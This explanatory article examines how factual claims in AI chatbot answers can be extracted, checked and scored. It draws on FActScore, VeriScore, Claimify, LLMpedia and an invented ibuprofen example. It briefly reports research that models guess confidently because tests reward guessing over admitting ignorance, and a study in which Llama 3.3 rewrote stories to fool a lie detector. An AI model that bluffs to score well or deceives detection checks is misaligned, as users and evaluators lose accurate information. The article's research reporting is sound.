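# Whether the factual claims in AI chatbot answers can be checked, and how users check them

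## What counts as a factual claim and what checking one involves

An AI chatbot answers questions in ordinary prose. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge body of text and writes by producing one likely fragment after another. A typical answer contains many statements about the world, and true and false ones can appear side by side. To know whether to trust an answer, a reader has to pick out the individual statements and check each one against evidence.

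A claim is a statement that something is so. "Ibuprofen is a painkiller" is a claim, while "Take it with food" is an instruction and "Which tablets are you on?" is a question. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) count only statements that someone could objectively verify as true or false. That definition suits a fact-checking program, but it makes every claim checkable by definition, whereas the wider one leaves open how much of an answer can be checked.

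### One answer, six claims

The following example is invented. A user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with them. The answer contains these claims:

- (a) Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.
- (b) A 2019 study of 4,200 patients measured the rise.
- (c) Many doctors prefer paracetamol.
- (d) Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969.
- (e) You should be fine for a day or two.
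- (f) It is the gentlest painkiller.

This answer can't be judged simply correct or incorrect, because some of its claims could be true and others false, and the one about 1969 has nothing to do with the user's safety. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in *FActScore*, where they had three AI systems write short biographies. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 separate pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones, so even a single sentence was too big to judge as one unit. In one pair of example biographies, two thirds of the facts in the first were supported and a tenth in the second, yet an all-or-nothing rule would score both at zero. They instead split each text into atomic claims, which state one thing only, and reported the fraction that a chosen source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*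 (2026) still presents this as the usual response to the difficulty of judging long answers.

However, there is no natural point at which a claim becomes "atomic". Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state. The California claim could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". It makes sense to stop splitting when the pieces could no longer get different verdicts. By that test, the claim about the 2019 study is not atomic, because the year, the head count and the finding could each be wrong separately.

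Judging claim by claim also has drawbacks. Min and colleagues give every atomic claim equal weight, which is tolerable for biographies, but in the ibuprofen answer it would make a wrong launch date as serious as a wrong reassurance. A score based only on the claims in an answer also doesn't account for omissions, so an answer with six true claims would score 100% even if it left out a vital warning. Human fact-checkers try to catch such omissions. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rates a compound statement overall after looking at the individual pieces, and one question it considers when choosing statements to check is whether a statement leaves a misleading impression.

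### Evidence and the three verdicts

Evidence is material that other people can examine and that bears on whether a claim is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, an early large collection of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. The annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information (from here on, "insufficient evidence"). For a verdict of supported or refuted, they also had to mark the exact sentences that justified it. Some claims required evidence from more than one page. For example, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, an annotator needs one sentence that puts the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

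Evidence can fail to support a claim without refuting it. For example, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "insufficient evidence" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. They did so because a person can hold two citizenships, although many people would call that evidence a refutation.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), an automatic method for scoring long answers, counts a claim with several parts as supported only if the evidence backs every part and contradicts none. One contradicted part is enough to refute the claim. If the evidence doesn't cover some part, or is mixed on it, the claim is "inconclusive", meaning the evidence is insufficient.

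All of these verdicts depend on the evidence used to check the claim. Min and colleagues ask whether a given source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true in general, because sources that people trust can conflict. A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong.

### Three meanings of "can this be checked?"

Whether a claim can be checked can mean whether any evidence could settle it, whether a given search can find that evidence, or whether a particular user can reach and understand the evidence with the time, effort and money they are willing to spend. People constantly switch between these meanings, and the answers often differ.

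A claim's wording determines whether any evidence could settle it, regardless of the resources available to check it. In *Ayer's Verificationism*, an excerpt from his book *Language, Truth, and Logic*, the philosopher A. J. Ayer considered the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what looking would involve, so he called the claim verifiable in principle though not in practice. Spacecraft have since photographed the far side, and the same claim can now be checked without rewording it. Ayer wanted to separate meaningful sentences from meaningless ones, but his distinction also applies to fact-checking. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a modern version of it, a written test that judges a claim's wording without outside evidence. The claim must be specific, unambiguous and objective. A mention of "the war" fails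 if nothing indicates which war, and so does speculation about the future with no stated condition.

A claim can pass that test even if a search can't settle it. Song and colleagues came across the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The meaning is clear enough, and a museum inventory might settle it. But Google's results didn't settle it, and the researchers' own extensive search found no evidence for or against it. The result of a check can also depend on how long the checker searches. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, then had experts with no suggested time limit search all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the same claims. The ordinary annotators had found about 72% of the evidence that the experts found.

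Whether a claim can be checked also depends on the user. Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors not to reject a reliable source because it is costly or hard to reach. A paywalled article or a book in a distant library still counts, since somebody else may be able to check it. That makes sense for an encyclopedia with many volunteers, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache has no volunteers to check the answer for them, and may not be able to understand a clinical trial even if it is free to read.

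### What checking the ibuprofen answer would take

The claim that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure looks easy to check. A quick search finds *Cautions with other medicines*, in which the NHS, Britain's health service, tells people on blood-pressure medicines to speak to their doctor before taking ibuprofen. That is enough for most users to act on, although a warning about combining drugs doesn't measure ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure.

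The measurements are less consistent. Ibuprofen is one of the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. The review *OTC analgesics and drug interactions* cites a pooled analysis of trials in which NSAIDs raised mean blood pressure by 5.0 millimetres of mercury. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* cites another, with an average rise of 3.3, in which the effect of ibuprofen itself was negligible. *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics* describes a three-week trial in 162 patients with treated hypertension, where over-the-counter ibuprofen made no significant difference compared with a placebo. The claim holds largely because it uses the word "can", which requires only that the rise happen in some people. If the word were "does", the evidence would conflict.

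If an answer names its study, a user can find it in seconds. For example, the title *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* is enough to find the 2012 paper by Aljadhey, Tu and colleagues. The invented answer identifies its 2019 study only by year and number of patients, so a user would have to go through every 2019 paper on ibuprofen and blood pressure looking for one with 4,200 patients. Finding one would support the claim, but failing to find one would not refute it, however long the search. Song and colleagues' raters considered a similar claim, that a systematic review on sex differences in nicotine's effects appeared in a named journal in 2019. They judged it too general to verify because it did not specify which review.

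The 1969 launch date is precise, public and easy to look up in a history of the drug. The only thing unclear is whether "went on sale" includes sale on prescription. This user has less reason to check the date than any of the other claims.

"Many doctors prefer paracetamol" is a factual claim about doctors' opinions. A survey or prescribing records could help check it, but only after somebody decides how many doctors count as "many" and which patients the claim covers. "Gentlest" is harder to check because it could refer to the stomach, the kidneys or blood pressure, and no evidence could settle it until someone picks a meaning. Professional fact-checkers avoid such statements. A student fellow writing for the journalism institute RJI talked to people at three American fact-checking organisations about how they choose claims, and reported that neither opinions nor predictions are suitable.

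"You should be fine for a day or two" is a prediction about one particular person, so a user can only partly check it against published sources. The NHS advises that most adults can use ibuprofen and that serious side effects are more likely with high doses or long use. *Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure medications?* warns of serious kidney damage in some people, particularly those who are older or dehydrated, and advises anyone who takes a diuretic (a "water pill") as well as blood-pressure medicine to avoid ibuprofen. By contrast, *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics* describes a seven-day trial in 25 patients aged 60 or over who took a diuretic and had mildly impaired kidneys. Ibuprofen produced no significant change in their blood pressure or kidney function, but a trial this small cannot rule out a harm that affects one person in a hundred.

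The user's age, the name of their tablets and the state of their kidneys would come closest to settling the matter. No web page contains those details, so an automatic fact-checker has no real hope of checking this claim. The user can look into it fairly easily, because a pharmacist could ask for the details in a short phone call. It is also the claim the user is most likely to act on.

### Where the sentences come from

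A chatbot can produce all six sentences without looking anything up. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, and when the model answers from memory, it uses only those numbers and the user's question. The sentence about the 2019 study therefore doesn't come from a stored document that someone could inspect.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this process produces fluent prose that gets some facts wrong. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because the training text repeats it so often. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the researchers predict mathematically that a model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong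 after this first stage of training. In May 2025 they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score.

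The figure of 4,200 patients in the ibuprofen answer is this kind of fact. The sentence would read just as well with 2,400. Its fluency is evidence that the model has learned how medical sentences are usually written, but almost no evidence that the number is correct.

Many chatbots can also search the web. The system sends queries to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces errors but argue that it does not eliminate them, because the model is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing decisive. A model with search can also get a detail wrong. In Min and colleagues' tests, the search-based system PerplexityAI described the baseball player Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week. An answer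 based on search can link to a page, which gives the user a place to start checking, but the user still has to find out whether the page supports the claim.

### Who gives the verdicts, and how far they agree

Checking by hand is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography and estimated that checking 6,500 would cost $26,000. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels claims or answers in place of a human rater. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, calls this circular reasoning, because one model's biases lead it to validate another's errors. It instead recommends checking atomic claims against outside authorities such as search engines and databases.

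How serious the objection is depends on the judge's task. Metropolitansky and Larson gave a model a sentence with its context and asked whether an extracted claim followed from it. The model's labels conflicted with their own in only 5 of 80 cases, but it had the evidence it needed in the text. The objection is much stronger when a judge has to rely on its memory of pharmacology, because it may have learned the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

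To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its labels with people's, and they need to know how well people agree with each other. Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are, because two raters who label at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

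In *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers labelled 100 claims from real ChatGPT conversations as worth checking or not. One chose "worth checking" for 43 claims and the other for 41. Random labels at those rates would match 51% of the time (0.43 × 0.41 + 0.57 × 0.59). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.672, equivalent to agreement on 84 of the 100 claims. On a second batch, extracted by a different method, kappa was 0.580, or agreement on 80.

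Song and colleagues call 0.73 "substantial" agreement, on a related measure for three raters. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out a stricter scale, proposed by McHugh for settings such as clinical laboratories, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate and 0.40 to 0.59 is weak. On that scale, agreement in the second batch was weak, even though the two raters were co-authors of the same study answering a yes-or-no question. An LLM judge that always gave the same answer as one of them would still disagree with the other on one claim in five.

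## How an unverifiable claim differs from a false one

A false claim conflicts with the facts. An unverifiable claim might be true, false, or too vague to be either, and the person checking it can't tell which.

The ibuprofen answer contains two kinds of unverifiable claims. "It is the gentlest painkiller" is too vague to verify, and more searching will never settle it. The claim about the 2019 study is clear enough but may lack evidence either way, though more searching might settle it.

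Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, counted false and unverifiable claims separately. They took 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim against web pages from a separate search for that claim. The final labels were 48.6% supported, 13.1% refuted, 29.2% insufficient evidence, and 9.1% impossible to evaluate (opinions, for example). Only two claims had no pages, so "insufficient evidence" nearly always meant that the pages found didn't settle the matter. The 9.1% is probably an underestimate, since a claim kept that label only if all three annotators chose it.

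Many papers use "unverifiable" both for claims whose wording can't be checked and for claims that lack evidence. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) told a model to extract only "verifiable" claims, meaning claims with checkable wording, then reported that 30.5% of them were "unverifiable", meaning that evidence was missing. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) has a category called "unverifiability hallucination" for claims that trustworthy sources don't support. (A hallucination, in this field, is roughly a fluent statement that is wrong or has no basis.) In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) includes unverifiable content in his description of hallucination, but his formula counts a claim only if it is both unsupported and incorrect. Even Niwa and colleagues, who use separate labels, write that about one in five "verifiable"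 claims is incorrect, although the figure covers only the claims their annotators could settle.

### Why silence is not refutation

Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the claim that a school opened in 1920. A page that dates the opening to 1850 refutes the claim, but a page that mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art does not, because both facts could be true whether or not the school opened in 1920.

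When a source would almost certainly include a claim if it were true, the claim's absence is evidence against it. If somebody's name is missing from the official list of Nobel laureates, they haven't won a Nobel Prize. But few sources are that complete. An encyclopedia article leaves out most of what is true about its subject, so a detail's absence is weak evidence against it, and weaker still when the article is short.

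Early scoring methods had no way to record this difference. FActScore, the 2023 method of Min and colleagues, had two verdicts for relevant claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, gives them as "Supported" and "Not-supported". *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) has a similar annotation guide, which defines "Not-supported" as anything that isn't supported, including facts that the Wikipedia page can't verify. That is fine for measuring how much of a text Wikipedia supports, but it is misleading to subtract the score from 100 and call the remainder the error rate.

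The same confusion can affect the labels that researchers use to test hallucination detectors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, looked at question-and-answer collections with short reference answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the reference is just "Paris". If a model answers "Paris, the capital of France", it adds a true detail that isn't in the reference, while "Paris, founded in 1887" adds a false one. A judge that looks for support in the reference will reject both answers, but a judge that looks for factual errors should reject only the one with the false date.

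Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models answer 300 questions each, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual errors. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed on 90.3% (kappa 0.808). Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers under different instructions. One set of instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support. Another stated that a detail missing from the reference is not the same as one the reference contradicts.

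The most extreme result came when GPT-5.4 judged 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B. The human found errors in 153 of them. Under the instructions that required support, GPT-5.4 flagged 297, and its kappa with the human was 0.021, barely above chance. Under the instructions that separated absence from contradiction, it flagged 176, and kappa rose to 0.619. With the same judge and the same answers, the change in instructions lowered the "hallucination rate" from 99% to 59%.

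Not every judge reacted like this. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed on the same 300 answers (0.693 to 0.706), apparently because it already tended to accept correct additions. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, overcorrected and missed 117 of the 153 faulty answers. The stricter instructions also forbid outside knowledge, while the other set lets a judge use what it remembers to catch a false detail. Still, there is direct evidence that harmless additions caused many of the wrong flags. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers and reran the strict instructions, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

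### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia shows how large the share of undecided claims can be in ordinary informative prose. It is an encyclopedia that language models wrote without looking anything up. Saeed and Razniewski started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model proposed six or seven section headings, wrote the article, and marked names as links. Filters removed duplicates and generic words such as "engineer", and each remaining link became the subject of a new article. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025, produced about a million articles this way. Because the subjects came from the model's own articles, they include many that no test-writer would have thought to ask about.

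Checking a million articles would cost too much, so the researchers took a random sample of 1,000. An even smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten atomic claims from each article. Following VeriScore, the researchers instructed it to keep only checkable statements and skip opinions, hedged language and anything vague. As a result, most claims that are unverifiable as worded were not counted.

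A program then looked up each subject on Wikipedia using only the subject's name, so that the article being checked could not influence the choice of evidence. Next, gpt-4.1-nano compared the claims with the Wikipedia article and gave each claim one of the three verdicts. The researchers instructed it never to treat missing information as a refutation. In case it did so anyway, a program changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the model's explanation contained a phrase like "does not mention", which happened to 2.3% of the refutations.

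Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For those subjects, the judge marked 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient (percentages are rounded).

### One set of claims, two scores

So how accurate is gpt-5-mini on these subjects? It depends on what happens to the undecided claims, meaning the 30.5% with insufficient evidence. Write s for the number of supported claims, r for refuted, u for undecided, and N for the total. Saeed and Razniewski report four figures:

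- precision = s / (s + r)
- true rate = s / N
- false rate = r / N
- unverifiable rate = u / N

Precision leaves out the undecided claims, and 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2) is about 98%. The "true rate" includes them in the total, which gives 68%. Nothing about the model or its claims has changed between the two scores. (The paper's own precision figure is 97.1%, because it works out precision for each article and then averages. An article with one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight undecided ones scores 50%, and it counts as much as an article where the judge settled all ten.)

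Both conventions are in use. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text, labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, but scores a model by the share of all its claims that are supported. An undecided claim therefore lowers the score as much as a refuted one.

"True rate" is a poor name for the share of claims that the evidence supports, because the share that is actually true could be higher. Assuming the judge's other verdicts are correct, 68.4% of the claims are true if every undecided claim is false, and (s + u) / N, or about 99%, are true if every undecided claim is true. The real figure could lie anywhere between these limits, which differ by the undecided share.

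If q is the fraction of undecided claims that are true, then the true share of all claims is 68.4% + q × 30.5%. Reporting the 98% precision as the model's accuracy assumes that q is also about 98%, meaning that claims Wikipedia doesn't settle are true as often as claims it does. Reporting 68% as the accuracy assumes that q is zero. Neither assumption is very plausible.

Saeed and Razniewski stress that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But every MMLU question has an answer key, so no answers are undecided. The 21-point gap is therefore calculated by counting every undecided claim as wrong. If q were above about 0.7, the gap would disappear.

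The range widens when the other 433 subjects are included. Wikipedia has no article on them, so the researchers searched a second set of sources, built around 133 vetted websites, and found usable evidence for 311. The judge marked 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects as supported and 0.6% as refuted. If all the claims about the remaining 122 subjects count as undecided, the share of true claims in the whole sample is between about 57% and 99%.

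### Does the model make more errors on obscure subjects?

Subjects more links away from Vannevar Bush tend to be more obscure. Wikipedia covers fewer of them, and the verdicts also change. The last column below adds the undecided claims to the refuted ones to show the range in which the false share could lie.

| Links from the start | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Possible false share |
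|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2–6% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 1–15% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 1–27% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 1–44% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth", and that the evidence does not cover the model's knowledge. They reason that because the share of refuted claims stays flat, the error rate must be flat too.

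I don't think that follows, and the trouble is in how a refutation comes about.

A false claim gets the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that conflicts with it. If 2% of claims about famous subjects are false and Wikipedia contradicts half of those, the judge will refute 1%. If 20% of claims about obscure subjects are false, but the articles are so short that they contradict only one false claim in twenty, the judge will also refute 1%. A flat refuted share could mean that errors stayed constant and coverage didn't matter, or that errors rose while coverage fell.

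Other results in the paper give some reason to suspect that the undecided claims contain more errors than the settled ones. The researchers compared three models on 1,000 subjects that all three had written about. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims but only 79.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's, and most of that difference came from undecided claims. Thin evidence can't explain the difference, because the Wikipedia articles were the same for each model. Llama might have included more true details that Wikipedia omits, but its precision was also lower (95.2% against 98.5%), which makes it more likely that some of its extra undecided claims were wrong.

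Precision may also fall with distance, though the evidence is weak. By the paper's per-article average, the refuted share of settled claims rises from 1.3% at two links to 3.5% at six, but pooling the claims gives a much smaller rise, to about 1.8%. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays gives a theoretical reason to expect a rise, since it implies more errors on facts that the training text rarely repeats, and obscure subjects involve many such facts.

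The most direct test is to search for more evidence on the undecided claims. In 2023, Min and colleagues did this on a small scale, searching the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support. They found support for three. If q were also 10% for LLMpedia, the true share would be about 71%. But the 30 claims came from an older model and could include some that Wikipedia contradicted, and a claim may be true even if a web search finds no support for it.

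An example in Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, points the other way. The article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics yielded ten claims. Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided, and the vetted websites supported five of those six. If q were five sixths everywhere, the true share would be about 94%. But the researchers picked this one article to demonstrate their site, and its subject has plenty of material online, so it is weak evidence about the typical case.

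The companion paper repeats the claim about falsehoods, but its abstract describes the undecided claims more carefully: "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". That is the reading the data support. To narrow the range, people would need to thoroughly research a random sample of undecided claims about both famous and obscure subjects.

### How much the search and the judge matter

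Searching by subject name alone keeps the evidence independent of the article but misses a lot of evidence. If the model writes that an engineer sat on a certain committee, the proof may be on the committee's page, which the program never opens. The judge would then mark the claim undecided even though Wikipedia contains the answer. A name can also be ambiguous, since there is a Dresden in Germany and others in the United States. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their system can merge different subjects that share a name.

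The undecided share changes with the sources as well. For articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, 13.3% of gpt-5-mini's claims were undecided when checked against Wikipedia and 23.0% when checked against the vetted websites, where the program read at most three pages per subject. In a separate test on 500 articles with the same writing settings, the judge refuted 4.5% of claims and left 6.0% undecided. The 30.5% figure for gpt-5-mini is therefore specific to the subjects, search method and judge used.

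Searching for each claim individually should help, but it won't remove the problem. Niwa and colleagues had human annotators do this, and they still found insufficient evidence for 29.2% of claims. The study used questions based on online rumours and accepted evidence only from approved websites, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The judge, gpt-4.1-nano, is another weak point. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that a small model trained for fact-checking did substantially worse than larger models on claims that require several steps of reasoning. That was a different model, but the result is a reason to look closely at how the researchers tested their judge.

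A human annotator reviewed a sample of 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each type, along with the claims and evidence. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. Seeing the verdict first may have made the annotator more likely to agree with it.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator's totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. These totals and the agreement rates can't both be right. If the annotator agreed with 81.8% of the 33 refutations, or 27 of them, then the annotator must have labelled at least 27 claims refuted, not 24. A smaller check of the web verdicts also has an impossible figure, 93.3% agreement on ten claims.

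Even if the errors cancel in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, they may not cancel in the full set of claims, where "supported" is more than fifty times as common as "refuted". If 12.1% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, about 8% of all claims are affected, and the lower limit on the share of claims that are true drops from 68% to about 60%. If a quarter of those wrong verdicts should have been "refuted", the refuted share rises from 1.2% to more than 3%. These estimates are rough because they rest on four disagreements out of 33, but they show that the 1.2% figure is much less certain than it looks.

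Changing the checker can change the results even more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck found no support for 28.8% of the claims, while an LLM judge found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. The audit doesn't treat either checker as authoritative and focuses on the claims where they agree, which is sensible when no human labels are available.

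### Do liars avoid details that can be checked?

With people, a lack of checkable detail can be a sign of lying. According to what psychologists call the verifiability approach, liars give details to sound convincing but avoid ones that an investigator could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote true or false accounts of a recent half-hour, and the liars included fewer checkable details but just as many uncheckable ones. In a follow-up, the same team warned people that someone would check their statements and found a very large difference (1.14 standard deviations). *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) independently repeated that experiment with 72 people and found a difference less than half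 as big, at 0.50, while counting all the details separated liars from truth-tellers better, at 0.80. *The Verifiability Approach*, a meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, puts the average at 0.42. The effect seems real but modest, and it depends on a speaker who knows the truth and worries about getting caught. A chatbot that produces a wrong birthday gives an exact date that anyone can look up, and its answers can be vague for unrelated reasons, including what its training rewarded. The nearest test on a language model is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to fool an automatic lie detector. Its rewrites showed the verbal signs of truthfulness even when it was told to make a true story sound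 false.

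## Splitting an answer into claims and sorting out the checkable ones

Saeed and Razniewski used a small model to extract a list of claims from each article in their encyclopedia, then reported that 30.5% of the claims were undecided. Claim extraction determines which statements are counted. A program that leaves out vague statements makes an answer look more checkable, and one that repeats claims can make the answer look more accurate.

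### Turning the ibuprofen answer into a list

Suppose the invented ibuprofen answer reads: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. A 2019 study of 4,200 patients measured the rise. Many doctors prefer paracetamol. Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969. You should be fine for a day or two. It is the gentlest painkiller. Take it with food. Which tablets are you on?"

Extraction starts by selecting the sentences with factual content, which removes the instruction about food and the closing question. Methods such as VeriScore skip instructions because they aren't true or false, though an instruction that gives the wrong dose, for example, can be dangerous too.

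The next step is to resolve ambiguity. In "It is the gentlest painkiller", "it" could mean ibuprofen or paracetamol. Most readers would pick ibuprofen because the user asked about it, but readers might disagree about the meaning if the sentence came straight after the one about paracetamol.

Decontextualisation then rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own. "You" becomes "a person who takes tablets for high blood pressure". Rewriting "Many doctors prefer paracetamol" takes some guesswork, because the answer leaves out what they prefer it to and for which patients.

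The next step is splitting, and each claim has to repeat enough of the original sentence to make sense alone. A careless split of the sentence about the study produces "The study took place in 2019" and "The study had 4,200 patients", which nobody could check because neither identifies the study.

The last step drops whatever is unverifiable as worded. In the resulting list, the words in italics come from the context.

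| Source | Claim after rewriting and splitting | Checkable as worded? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. | Yes |
| (b) | A 2019 study measured how much *ibuprofen* raises *blood pressure*. | Yes |
| (b) | A 2019 study of how much *ibuprofen* raises *blood pressure* had 4,200 patients. | Yes |
| (c) | Many doctors prefer paracetamol *to ibuprofen for people who take blood-pressure tablets*. | Borderline |
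| (d) | Ibuprofen went on sale in the UK in 1969. | Yes |
| (e) | *A person who takes tablets for high blood pressure* should be fine *if they take ibuprofen* for a day or two. | No |
| (f) | *Ibuprofen* is the gentlest painkiller. | No |

Six claims have become seven. If (c) passes, 71% of them are checkable, and if it fails, 57% are.

### VeriScore: one set of instructions

VeriScore, a 2024 method by Song and colleagues, splits an answer into claims and selects the checkable ones in a single step. A language model receives one sentence at a time, along with the user's question and up to three sentences before it and one after. It returns either a list of checkable claims or a note that there are none. Its instructions are to extract claims that each describe a single event or state, "with all necessary modifiers", and to leave out opinions, personal experiences, hypotheticals and advice.

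These claims aren't always atomic. Song and colleagues argue that some statements stop making sense when split, such as one about the precedent that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set for later presidents. VeriScore would probably keep the sentence about the 2019 study as one claim, so a wrong head count would make the whole claim false.

The researchers compared VeriScore with SAFE, an earlier method that extracts nearly everything. For each of 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources ranging from Wikipedia to Reddit stories, three raters chose the list of claims that covered the checkable content better and included less uncheckable content. They chose VeriScore's list in 334 of the 360 judgements (93%) and were unanimous on 99 of the 120 texts. However, to save time and money, the researchers left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims. Comparing the two lists also doesn't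 measure how much checkable content both missed.

Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompt. They found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in fiction, 0.92 in responses to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, 1.71 in explanations for laypeople and 2.08 in biographies. The number of checkable claims per sentence in chatbot text therefore depends heavily on what people ask for.

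### Claimify: separate stages

Claimify, a 2025 method by Metropolitansky and Larson, gives the model a separate task at each of three stages. During selection, the model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes the unverifiable parts from mixed ones. During disambiguation, it looks for words with unclear references and grammar that allows several readings. For example, a sentence crediting AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B" could mean both advances at both companies, or one at each.

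The model resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. The decomposition stage splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense alone and puts inferred words in square brackets, so a checker can see that the chatbot didn't write them.

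Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. Three annotators, including one of the researchers, labelled 6,490 sentences and found a factual claim in 63% of them. Claimify matched 91.8% of these labels and VeriScore matched 79.0%. VeriScore rarely picked a sentence without a factual claim, but it missed about a third of the sentences that had one. Claimify missed 6% of them, and SAFE missed almost none because it picked nearly every sentence.

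These error rates imply that VeriScore finds something checkable in about 43% of the sentences, Claimify in 63% and SAFE in 97%. All three processed the same answers, so anyone reporting how much of a chatbot's output is checkable needs to say which extractor they used.

Claimify's claims also covered more of the verifiable details within sentences, at 87.6% compared with 56.1% for VeriScore. About 99% of the claims from each program followed from the source text.

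Claimify and VeriScore are much closer on decontextualisation. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulations. The original sentence was about his comments on a podcast about electric vehicles, but the claim leaves that out. A checker might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right. To test for this problem, the researchers had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and looked at whether the extra context changed the verdict or the evidence behind it. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed and 78.3% of VeriScore's did, so about one in five from either program was missing context that mattered. With Bing, the difference between the programs was not statistically significant.

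Selection seems to be the stage that contributes most to Claimify's performance. Removing it lowered the system's score for including verifiable details and excluding unverifiable ones from 83.7 to 54.4. Removing disambiguation instead lowered the score to 75.9. Neither change made a significant difference to the decontextualisation results.

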